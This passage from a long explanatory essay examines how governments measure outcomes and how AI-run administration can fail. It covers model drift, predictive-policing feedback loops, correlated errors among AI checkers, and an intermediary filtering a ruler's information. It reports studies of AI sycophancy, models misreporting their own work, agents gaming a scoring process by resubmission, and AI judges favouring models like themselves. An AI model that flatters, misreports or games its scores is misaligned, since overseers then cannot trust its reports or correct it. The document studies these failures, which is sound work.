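
The revisions he objected to are how the bureau corrects its figures. It surveys about 120,000 employers and government agencies every month, and because some answer late, it recalculates each month's total twice. Once a year it compares the survey with tax records covering nearly all employers. Those records come from a separate process, so they can reveal errors that more survey replies would not.

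The dismissal did not make the figures more flattering. A career official became acting head, and in September the bureau estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had reported. At the end of that month the White House withdrew its nominee for the post, E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Many people compile the figures by published methods, and the head sees them only when they are finished, so replacing the head has little effect on them. If an AI system compiled the figures, whoever controlled its instructions could change them much more.

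Firing someone over a large revision could also do slower damage, because it gives other statisticians a reason to make smaller ones. They would then be unable to take back an old figure, like Putkaradze's advisers. Outsiders might find this hard to detect, though published methods help. *The problem with China's unreliable data* (2025) quotes the economist Eswar Prasad as saying of the American case that "we know what the problems are". China, by contrast, does not publish a quarterly breakdown of GDP into consumption, investment and net exports, and in 2024 the IMF gave its national accounts a C on a scale from A to D.

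### What can be seen from outside

Instruments can record only physical traces, and many government mistakes leave none:

| Question | What an instrument can record | What someone must find out on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the harvest? | The area planted and how green the crop was | How much reached the barn, and who ate it |
| Is the air clean? | Particles at a monitor, smoke over a city | Whether a factory switches off its filters at times |
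| Did the city build the housing it promised? | New roofs and roads | Whether the heating works and anyone lives there |
| Was a benefit claim wrongly refused? | Nothing | What the claimant's payslips show |
| Are people afraid to complain? | Almost nothing | What they would say if they felt safe |

Satellites can detect only some signs of hunger. They could have exposed China's false grain reports of 1958, but in 1959 the country grew more than enough food to keep everyone alive, so an accurate harvest estimate might have reassured the central government while families starved.

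AI is making the visible part much cheaper to measure. In July 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that condenses optical images, radar and other measurements into a short numerical description of every 10-metre square of land. A ministry mapping maize could visit a few thousand fields, note what grew there, and train a small program to recognise similar descriptions elsewhere. The visits matter because a program trained on village returns instead would reproduce the villages' exaggerations.

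Estimates can be biased even when the training data are honest. If a program is trained to minimise its average squared error, its estimates will be pulled towards the average. Suppose the images explain half the variation in yields, and the average yield is 4 tonnes a hectare. Villages that harvested 2 tonnes a hectare will then appear, on average, to have harvested 3, so a disaster looks like a poor year. To measure this bias, the ministry would still need people to visit a random sample of fields that were not used to train the program.

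Control over the instrument matters as much as its accuracy. One reason Martinez could use American satellites is that autocrats in other countries cannot alter what they record, although a ruler in Washington could. In 2025 the Defense Department announced that it would stop sharing some weather data from the same family of satellites, then reversed the decision after scientists objected. Other governments and private companies also operate satellites, so no single ruler could hide a country from everyone, though he could stop his own ministries and citizens from using foreign images.

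Officials will also adapt to any measure their superiors use to judge them. Night lights have been a good check partly because no official's promotion depended on them. If a ruler began to rank mayors by brightness, the easiest way for them to raise their rank would be to leave the street lamps on.

Someone must also decide how to turn a reading into a figure. Barcelona and colleagues reasonably took China's long-run trend from official GDP, and they state the assumption openly. If a ruler told an AI system to start from last year's official total, the system would carry over much of the error it was supposed to catch, and the ruler might not remember giving the instruction.

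## How administrative models go wrong as society changes

A system that starts from last year's official total will go wrong when this year is different. Any fixed model that a government has trained on past cases will also become less accurate as the population or the rules of social life change, even if nobody tampers with it. Statisticians call this drift.

Suppose a benefit office trains a model to predict which claimants are hiding income, using several thousand old cases that investigators have settled. In those cases, claimants with irregular bank deposits were much more likely than others to be hiding work, so the model flags everyone who has such deposits.

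### Two kinds of drift

Let X be the recorded features of a claim, such as bank deposits, and Y be what the office wants to know, here whether the claimant is hiding income. Drift can affect P(X), how common each feature is among claimants, and P(Y|X), how likely a claimant with given features is to be hiding income.

P(X) changes if a factory closes and its former workers claim benefits while doing casual jobs. Twice as many claimants now have irregular deposits, but the same share of them hide income. P(Y|X) changes if people who work off the books start taking cash, while honest claimants start selling old clothes online. Irregular deposits are then as common as before, but they are a much weaker sign of hidden work. The table shows both changes for an office with 10,000 claims:

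| | Training year | P(X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with irregular deposits, all flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged claimants who are hiding income | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Other claimants who are hiding income | 90 | 80 | 290 |
| Share of those hiding income whom the model flags | 82% | 91% | 41% |

When P(X) changes, the office needs twice as many investigators, but the flags are as reliable as before. Anyone monitoring the claims would notice the change. When P(Y|X) changes, the office receives the usual mix of claims and the model flags the usual 1,000 people, but its flags are only half as reliable. Its overall accuracy falls only from 93 to 89 per cent, because most claimants are honest. The office will discover the problem only if someone finds out who was hiding income.

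Models used to estimate poverty in Afghanistan failed in a similar way. Low-income countries typically survey household spending only once every seven years. In between, statisticians can estimate poverty from things that are easier to record, such as housing and education. *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, a post on the World Bank's data blog, describes a test of this method on past surveys. Afghan poverty rose from 38.3 per cent in 2011–12 to 54.5 per cent in 2016–17, but models trained on the first survey put the later figure at between 34 and 43 per cent. The estimates were too low because families had become poorer while their housing and schooling stayed much the same.

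*Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) compares four kinds of model, from simple linear regression to deep learning. The complex models did not solve the problem. Asking about things that change quickly, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, did help. With such questions, the simple regression gave 53.3 per cent. In Rwanda, where living standards were rising, all four models did well without them. The old questions therefore failed when a government most needed accurate figures. The new ones can fail too, because the method still requires a stable relationship between the answers and household welfare.

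### How fast accuracy falls

Most published measurements of drift come from tests on historical data, because few agencies report how well their models work over time, and some have checked very little. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

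Many poorer countries decide who should receive aid using a proxy means test, a formula that estimates whether a household is poor from features such as the number of rooms and children. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured the formula's errors using ten years of national surveys from four African countries. Even with up-to-date data, its average rate of wrongly including or excluding households was 42.4 per cent, and this rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update every five to eight years, by which time the rate would be about 51 to 56 per cent.

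Most of this decline came from outdated records, which contributed about three times as much as changes in how household features relate to poverty. A family that had three rooms and two children at registration may now have one room and four children, but the formula still uses the old figures. Retraining the model would therefore fix only a small part of the problem unless someone also collected the household data again.

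People's judgements go out of date too, but perhaps more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes earlier research in Burkina Faso that compared a proxy means test with villagers' own choices of who was poor. The test was better at first, but the villagers' choices were better after a year. The villagers had given more weight to features that predicted future poverty.

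Newer tests outside public administration also show decline. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud-detection model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions did 6 to 10 per cent better than the original, but they declined too. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), one kind of hospital model lost 24.8 per cent of its performance in eight years at one hospital. Another lost only 1.8 per cent but had the poorest worst-case performance to begin with, so a slow decline doesn't prove that a model is good.

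Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applicants, but the results don't show whether its errors came from drift or from other faults. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who choose which applications to investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the investigations the caseworkers started found nothing wrong. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones. Developers corrected this by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. But some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, the Pulitzer Center reports, and the city scrapped the system. The caseworkers were also biased, wrongly flagging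 women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Why offices rarely learn the outcome

A government usually has to wait much longer to check its predictions than a shop that forecasts the next day's sales. If a model predicts in March who will still be unemployed in a year, nobody can score those predictions until the following March. If a recession starts in the meantime, the office using the model may make a year of decisions before it has any results.

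Many decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether they were right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, so nobody learns whether the jailed defendants would have returned. The records of released defendants are a poor guide to what the jailed ones would have done, because the judge had reasons for treating the two groups differently.

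Other agencies also lack outcome data for some cases. A child-protection hotline learns the outcome of a call only if staff decide to investigate it (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misstate a credit model's accuracy for all applicants.

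In the benefit office, investigators check the 1,000 flagged claimants and find that only 200 are hiding income, compared with 400 in the training year. They can tell that irregular deposits have become a poor sign of hidden income. But they never investigate the 290 who now take payment in cash, so a new model trained on the investigated cases will not learn to find them.

Disagreement between officials can partly fill this gap. Suppose that one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and another 80 per cent, and that each case goes to one of them at random. Researchers can take the defendants whom the lenient judge released and let a model choose which of them to jail, until only 80 per cent of that judge's original defendants remain free. They can then compare how often the defendants released by the model and by the strict judge failed to return to court. *The Selective Labels Problem*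 calls this method contraction. It depends on having judges who differ, so it would not work in a country where copies of one model decided every case the same way.

Claimants also respond to the rules. If people learn that irregular deposits attract investigators, those hiding work will ask to be paid in cash, just as citizens avoid words that a censor looks for. Honest claimants may turn down an occasional day's work because the deposit might trigger an investigation. In both cases the office would see fewer suspicious deposits, even though honest claimants had lost income and hidden work had become harder to find.

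### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that decides a borrower is risky and charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

A government debt collection office could do the same. Suppose that 20 per cent of people who owe money would miss payments on ordinary terms. The office sets stricter terms for people with higher predicted risk, and these terms add 0.3 percentage points to the real risk for each point predicted. The model first predicts 20 per cent, and 26 per cent miss payments. The office retrains it on that result, so it predicts 26 per cent, and 27.8 per cent miss payments. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 28.6 per cent.

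The model now correctly predicts that 28.6 per cent will miss payments. But the strict terms themselves cause 8.6 percentage points of that, and the office can't discover this by comparing predictions with outcomes. It would find out only if it left some people on ordinary terms.

Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable model. If each point of predicted default risk added more than one point of real risk, the prediction would rise with every round until nearly everyone defaulted. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, and that it can fail to converge if any of these requirements is missing.

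### Following the police for 50 rounds

Predictive policing, which uses a model to decide where to send patrols, can create the same feedback loop as the model that predicted unrest from arrests. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a loop can send every officer to one area even when crime rates are almost equal across areas.

In a simplified version, a city has 1,000 patrols to divide between two districts. Each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. The city starts with 500 patrols in each district, then divides them each round in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round.

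| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

By the second round, the patrols match the real difference in crime. They then overshoot, because the extra patrols in district B add to the number of crimes recorded there. By round 50, B appears in the data to have more than a hundred times as much crime as A. The city's total has improved slightly, from 105 crimes found to 110, so a police chief who watched that total would see no reason to change anything.

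Ensign and colleagues ran their own model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. In one comparison of two areas, the area with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but the model eventually sent every patrol there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. Those reports can also be skewed, because people in some districts report fewer of the crimes they suffer.

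The remedy is to divide the crimes found in each district by the number of patrols sent there. In the example, this gives the right rates, 10 and 11 per cent, in every round. But it works only while enough patrols visit both districts. In round 50, the nine patrols in A have a 39 per cent chance of finding no crime.

The older method, hot spots policing, sends officers to places with many past crimes and has a similar problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore and found that predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate over 300 days. Its bias grew faster, however, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other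 cities had found. It is therefore hard to predict which group a loop will harm without testing it locally.

### When the supplier changes the model

When a ministry rents a language model from a company, the company may update the model, and the same claim with the same instructions may then get a different answer, although neither the law nor society has changed. If an update altered 1 per cent of results in an office that handles 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 households a year would get a different decision that no one in government had chosen.

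Suppliers don't always foresee the effects of an update. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. In a ministry, that tendency could affect which problems appear in a summary for the minister.

Errors caused by a model update are easier to detect than drift. The ministry can keep 2,000 old claims with known correct answers and run them through the model every night. If an update changed 1 per cent of results, about 20 of the 2,000 answers would change, and a person could read all of them in a day. The test can't detect drift, because the old claims predate the changes in society that cause it. Suppliers may also let customers stay on a fixed version, but they eventually withdraw old ones. A ruler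 who owned his models could avoid unexpected changes by a supplier, but he would still need the test for changes made by his own staff or systems.

### What the defences cost

Drift tests on inputs are the easiest defence. A program compares this month's claims with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Caseworkers used to do this informally, by noticing that a new kind of person was coming to the counter, but a program can do it more thoroughly. However, the test will miss a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and an alarm does not show that decisions have become worse. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested such methods on a loan model trained on data from 2008. By 2009 the inputs had shifted by 0.506 on the population stability index, on which analysts commonly treat anything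 above 0.25 as a large change. The model's scores had shifted by only 0.014. Neither figure measures how many more bad loans the model would have approved.

Scheduled retraining costs more because it needs new outcome data. Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of giving aid to the wrong households, and concluded that most programmes should update their data and formula every one to three years. Caseworkers and survey staff used to collect this information. An AI system could interview many households by phone, but it would miss those without phones, who are probably among the poorest.

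Retraining can also make things worse if the data come from the model's own decisions, as the patrols show. In an office without staff, AI systems would write most of the files. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites research showing that retraining stabilizes if a small enough share of the new data comes from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes the concern that models degenerate when trained repeatedly on generated text, which researchers call model collapse. A state run by AI would therefore need to keep records of what people said and did separate from what its systems wrote about them.

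Random audits can detect changes in P(Y|X) directly. The benefit office could draw 500 claimants at random from the 9,000 whom the model did not flag and investigate them fully. It would expect to find about five people hiding income in the training year and about 16 after the switch to cash, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At a day per case, the audit would occupy two or three investigators for a year. It would also put about 484 honest people through an investigation. Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department went much further and visited the home of every applicant.

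Of all the defences, audits used to depend most on caseworkers and investigators. An AI system could request payslips or phone an employer, which would settle many cases. It would have more trouble with a claimant who works for cash, because neither he nor his employer wants to admit it. For such cases, the state would need people to visit the workplace. They could be inspectors who only report facts and have no power over decisions.

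The office could also decide a small share of cases without the model. Suppose it approves 136 people, a random 2 per cent of the 6,800 refused in the earlier example, where 72 per cent of refusals were wrong. If the benefit is worth 6,000 a year, the payments come to 816,000, of which only about 228,000 goes to people who are not entitled to it. In return, the office can follow a group it would otherwise never have observed. The debt office could measure the effect of its strict terms in the same way, by leaving one debtor in twenty on ordinary terms.

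Human officials provided some of this variation unintentionally, because they disagreed with each other and sometimes overrode the program. A state without them would have to introduce it on purpose, by using a lottery to decide some claims. That would be technically easy, and a program would follow the lottery exactly, whereas a caseworker might make an exception for someone in obvious need. It would be harder to explain to a family why a lottery decided its claim.

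Some questions also need very large samples. If patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in another, the city would need roughly 15,000 randomly assigned patrols in each to detect the difference reliably. If it assigned 100 of its 1,000 patrols at random every round, this would take 300 rounds, and the crime rates would probably have changed by then. The city would do better to keep a fixed minimum of patrols in both districts, since dividing them slightly wrongly matters little when the rates are so close.

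## Whether AI systems can check and report on one another

Random audits and repeated tests take labour, and an AI-run state would have plenty of it. One system could decide benefit claims, a second could inspect the decisions, and a third could inspect the second. If one inspector missed too much, the state could add a hundred more at little cost.

### What a shared blind spot does

The formula for officials who might raise an alarm, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies to *n* independent checkers who each have a chance *p* of catching an error. Copies of one model are not independent, so let *b* be the share of errors that none of them can recognise, such as wrong refusals of people with back pay. The share of errors that at least one checker catches is then

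(1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The second factor approaches 1 as the state adds checkers, but the total can never exceed 1 − *b*. The table assumes that each checker has a 20 per cent chance of catching any error outside the blind spot:

| Checkers | Errors caught, no blind spot | Errors caught, *b* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% |

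With the blind spot, the last 80 checkers add less than one percentage point. They may also strengthen automation bias in an official who reads that 100 inspections found nothing wrong.

Adding a model from a rival supplier helps if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose each model misses 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 9 per cent of errors escape both, and the maximum share that can be caught rises from 70 to 91 per cent. If the first model also misses 80 per cent of the errors the rival misses, 24 per cent escape both, and the maximum rises only to 76 per cent.

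### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions, and of a second set of 71 models to about 14,000. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first set and 60 per cent in the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13 per cent of the time in the first set and 33 per cent in the second. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

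Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band.

In one study, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate. The study found a correlation but did not establish a cause, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

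Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so switching providers made errors hardly any more independent. But the errors of leading models and weaker, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07.

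*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, found that the correlation between the errors of the two best models, from Anthropic and Google, was only 0.12, while the average in a weaker group was 0.90. The study used just 62 tasks, too few to measure such correlations precisely. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that strong models fail in different ways when they check longer pieces of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, sometimes overlooked missing steps.

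Better models seem to share more mistakes on questions with fixed answers, where the evidence is strongest, but perhaps not on more open-ended work. A ministry would have to measure the overlap on its own cases. It might also benefit from pairing a strong checker with a weaker, unrelated one. If two strong models each miss 10 per cent of errors, and six in ten of those are the same, together they miss 6 per cent. Replacing the second with a weaker model that misses 30 per cent, independently of the first, would cut that to 3 per cent, though the weaker model would probably raise more false alarms.

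### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where *k* is the number of judges:

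*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Adding more judges with the same correlation, 0.391, could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391).

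People also share mistakes, but apparently fewer. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on these pairs is 5.8 independent votes. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer.

The nearest published equivalent of *b* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed 17 (5.2 per cent). On science questions that required a written answer, the rate was 12.7 per cent. The rate for mathematics was about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a ministry that measured only those correlations could badly underestimate *b*. Both tests used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured *b* for the mistakes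 of a government.

A panel of models can also produce the right answer without anyone knowing which model gave it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. A ministry could examine every case on which the models disagree, but someone would then have to establish the facts or the law.

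### One model for every office

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled what they call algorithmic monoculture, using the example of firms competing to hire people. Each firm can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or use its own judgement, which is less accurate but independent. Each may do best to use the algorithm whatever the others do, yet they can all end up with worse hires than if none had used it.

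Government offices don't compete for claimants, so the result does not transfer directly, but they would face a similar choice. Suppose the benefit, housing and health offices each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the people they should help. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse about one in 8,000 of the people who qualify for help from all of them. If they use one model that fails on the same people each time, all three refuse one in 20. Each office's error rate is 5 per cent either way, so no office would see the difference in its own figures.

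Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were probably poor candidates, since all the firms had the same job to fill.

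### Giving the checker its own evidence

A better checker can't make up for missing facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell if answers were sound, with and without the document the answers should have relied on. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent, no judge scored above 58.7 without the document or below 77.5 with it. Without it, stronger judges did hardly better than weaker ones. This suggests that giving the checker the warehouse worker's payslips would help her appeal more than using a more capable model.

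Plausible errors, such as four months of overtime recorded as one month's wage, are also harder to catch than obvious ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the software tools that AI agents were using. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found that adding an AI checker to a set of fixed rules reduced severe errors by 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on which AI agent was excluded from the analysis. One agent was checked by an identical copy of itself. When a larger model from another company replaced the copy, the agent's rate of severe errors fell by 2.1 points, but the uncertainty ranged from a 10.0-point drop to a 5.9-point rise,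 so the test can't show whether the change helped.

Checking also helps only if someone acts on the findings. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents checked their own work in more than 99 per cent of tasks, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected.

### The adviser as courtier

An AI adviser may have evidence that a policy is failing and still give the ruler a reassuring report. Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers the second model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the chat model learns to agree with them.

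Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, had models answer mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, and in 15 per cent they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Those models are now old, but newer work shows that training can easily bring the fault back. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (preprint 2025; *Nature* 2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to confirm users' false beliefs.

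Users may not object when an AI system flatters them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Volunteers rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. A ruler who chose between two advisers by how useful their reports seemed might well choose the worse one.

Developers and outside evaluators have found that recent models sometimes misreport their own work, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute.

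An AI adviser is easier to test for flattery than a human one. A ruler's staff could ask it for 1,000 assessments of the same failing irrigation scheme and mention in half of the requests that the ruler admires the scheme. Any consistent difference between the two sets of assessments would be flattery. A minister would remember the first request and guess the purpose of the second. The staff could then train the system until the difference disappeared, but if the ruler kept training it with his own ratings of its reports, he could teach it to flatter him again.

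### The Chancellor Trap

A ruler's view of his country also depends on which documents reach him and who writes the first draft of his reply. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that an intermediary who chooses the documents and drafts the replies can gain most of the power to govern, while the ruler keeps the formal right to decide. It starts from three episodes in Chinese history.

At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military documents came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. A famine report that reached him after he had approved a campaign could not affect that decision. A Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor in 1380, but no emperor could answer every document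 himself, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could write his own, but approving the draft was much less work.

Niu sees the same three mechanisms in modern AI, none of which requires a system that seeks power. Training on human approval rewards agreement. Search systems rank documents by how similar they are to the question and pass on only the top few. If a ruler asks how the harvest campaign is going, a report about villagers stripping bark from trees may rank too low to reach him. Drafting systems then produce a fluent reply that takes seconds to approve but hours to check.

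Niu cites Robodebt as an example of software that kept bad news from the Cabinet. The example doesn't fit well, because officials, not software, left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

Niu's statistical test is weak, as the paper acknowledges. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 yearly observations. After a country's public services moved further online, the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures, was less likely to contain any incident from that country. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. This result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A second version of the test is significant but relies on only six countries.

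Niu calls the test a "plausibility probe" and accepts that governments with better digital services may simply have fewer failures. The index also measures online services, not AI systems through which ministers see their files.

One practical remedy Niu proposes is for search systems to log the documents they retrieve but leave out, with the reason for each. If a system left out 10,000 village reports and 100 of them mentioned hunger, an aide who read 200 of the omitted reports at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. This would work even if every AI checker shared the search system's blind spot.

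### Repairing faults that someone has named

AI systems can help find faults in other automated checkers if there is a way to confirm those faults. *Veritas* (2026) examined programs that score AI agents' work. An AI agent helped look for weaknesses, and the researchers ran test answers through the programs to confirm them. In one set, 27 of 82 programs accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one.

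In August 2026 an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), went further and had AI agents repair faults in other models. It covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

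For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150.

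These methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In experiments testing which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete version closed 23 or 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on sycophancy, depending on the comparison. Agents were also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspected cases, so the count would miss any kinds of cheating that this model fails to recognise.

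The results carried over to new tests of a fault the agents already knew about, but only when the agents had developed their methods on several different tests for that fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the agents have nothing to measure their work against when a fault has no test, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models. Agents would face the same problem with an outdated model in the benefit office. They could probably retrain it quickly, but only if someone gave them correctly labelled claims.

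Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the remaining errors to be unusually hard to find. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve, so it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those that they don't. Later research can usually expose such mistakes, but they doubt that this will happen in time when an error leads people to deploy a dangerous system. They offer an argument about safety research, not an experimental result. In government, many mistakes show up later, when families go hungry or claimants appeal, so there is more chance to learn from them if reports of them reach the government.

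Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest ways to shorten the delay. A model could study earlier generations of AI systems and predict which new faults to test for. Another program could turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test. In the benefit office, such a program could build a test for the back-pay error from three or four complaints instead of thousands. Those complaints would still have to come from people like the warehouse worker, who know what they earned.

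## Do automated systems or human officials catch more of their own errors?

Critics of automated government point to scandals such as Robodebt, and its defenders point to slow and inconsistent officials. A fair comparison has to judge automated systems and human officials by the same three measures. The first is the error share, the percentage of decisions that are wrong. The second is detection time, from the first wrong decision until somebody finds the fault behind it. The third is repair time, from then until everyone affected has a correct decision and any money they are owed.

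Accuracy alone cannot settle the question. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and its staff get 8 per cent of them wrong, for many unrelated reasons. That comes to 48,000 wrong decisions in five years. A program that got 2 per cent wrong would make 12,000. Then the law changes, nobody updates the program, and its error rate jumps to 20 per cent. That adds 1,800 wrong decisions a month, so after 20 months the program has lost its advantage of 36,000. Whether it makes fewer errors than the staff over the five years depends on whether somebody finds and stops the fault before then.

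### How much officials disagree

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American judges who decide asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 per cent. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that the chance of winning a typical disability benefit appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on the judge.

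Gaps like these set a minimum for the error rate. If a court assigns cases at random, both judges see the same mix of applicants. If *t* per cent of them deserve asylum, the strict judge must be wrong in at least *t* − 5 per cent of cases and the lenient one in at least 88 − *t* per cent. These add up to 83 whatever *t* is, so the two judges' average error rate is at least 41.5 per cent. The same reasoning gives at least 23 per cent for the two most different disability judges. Both pairs are extremes, and most judges fall between them. The calculation also assumes that each case has one right answer, which a judge weighing a refugee's credibility might dispute.

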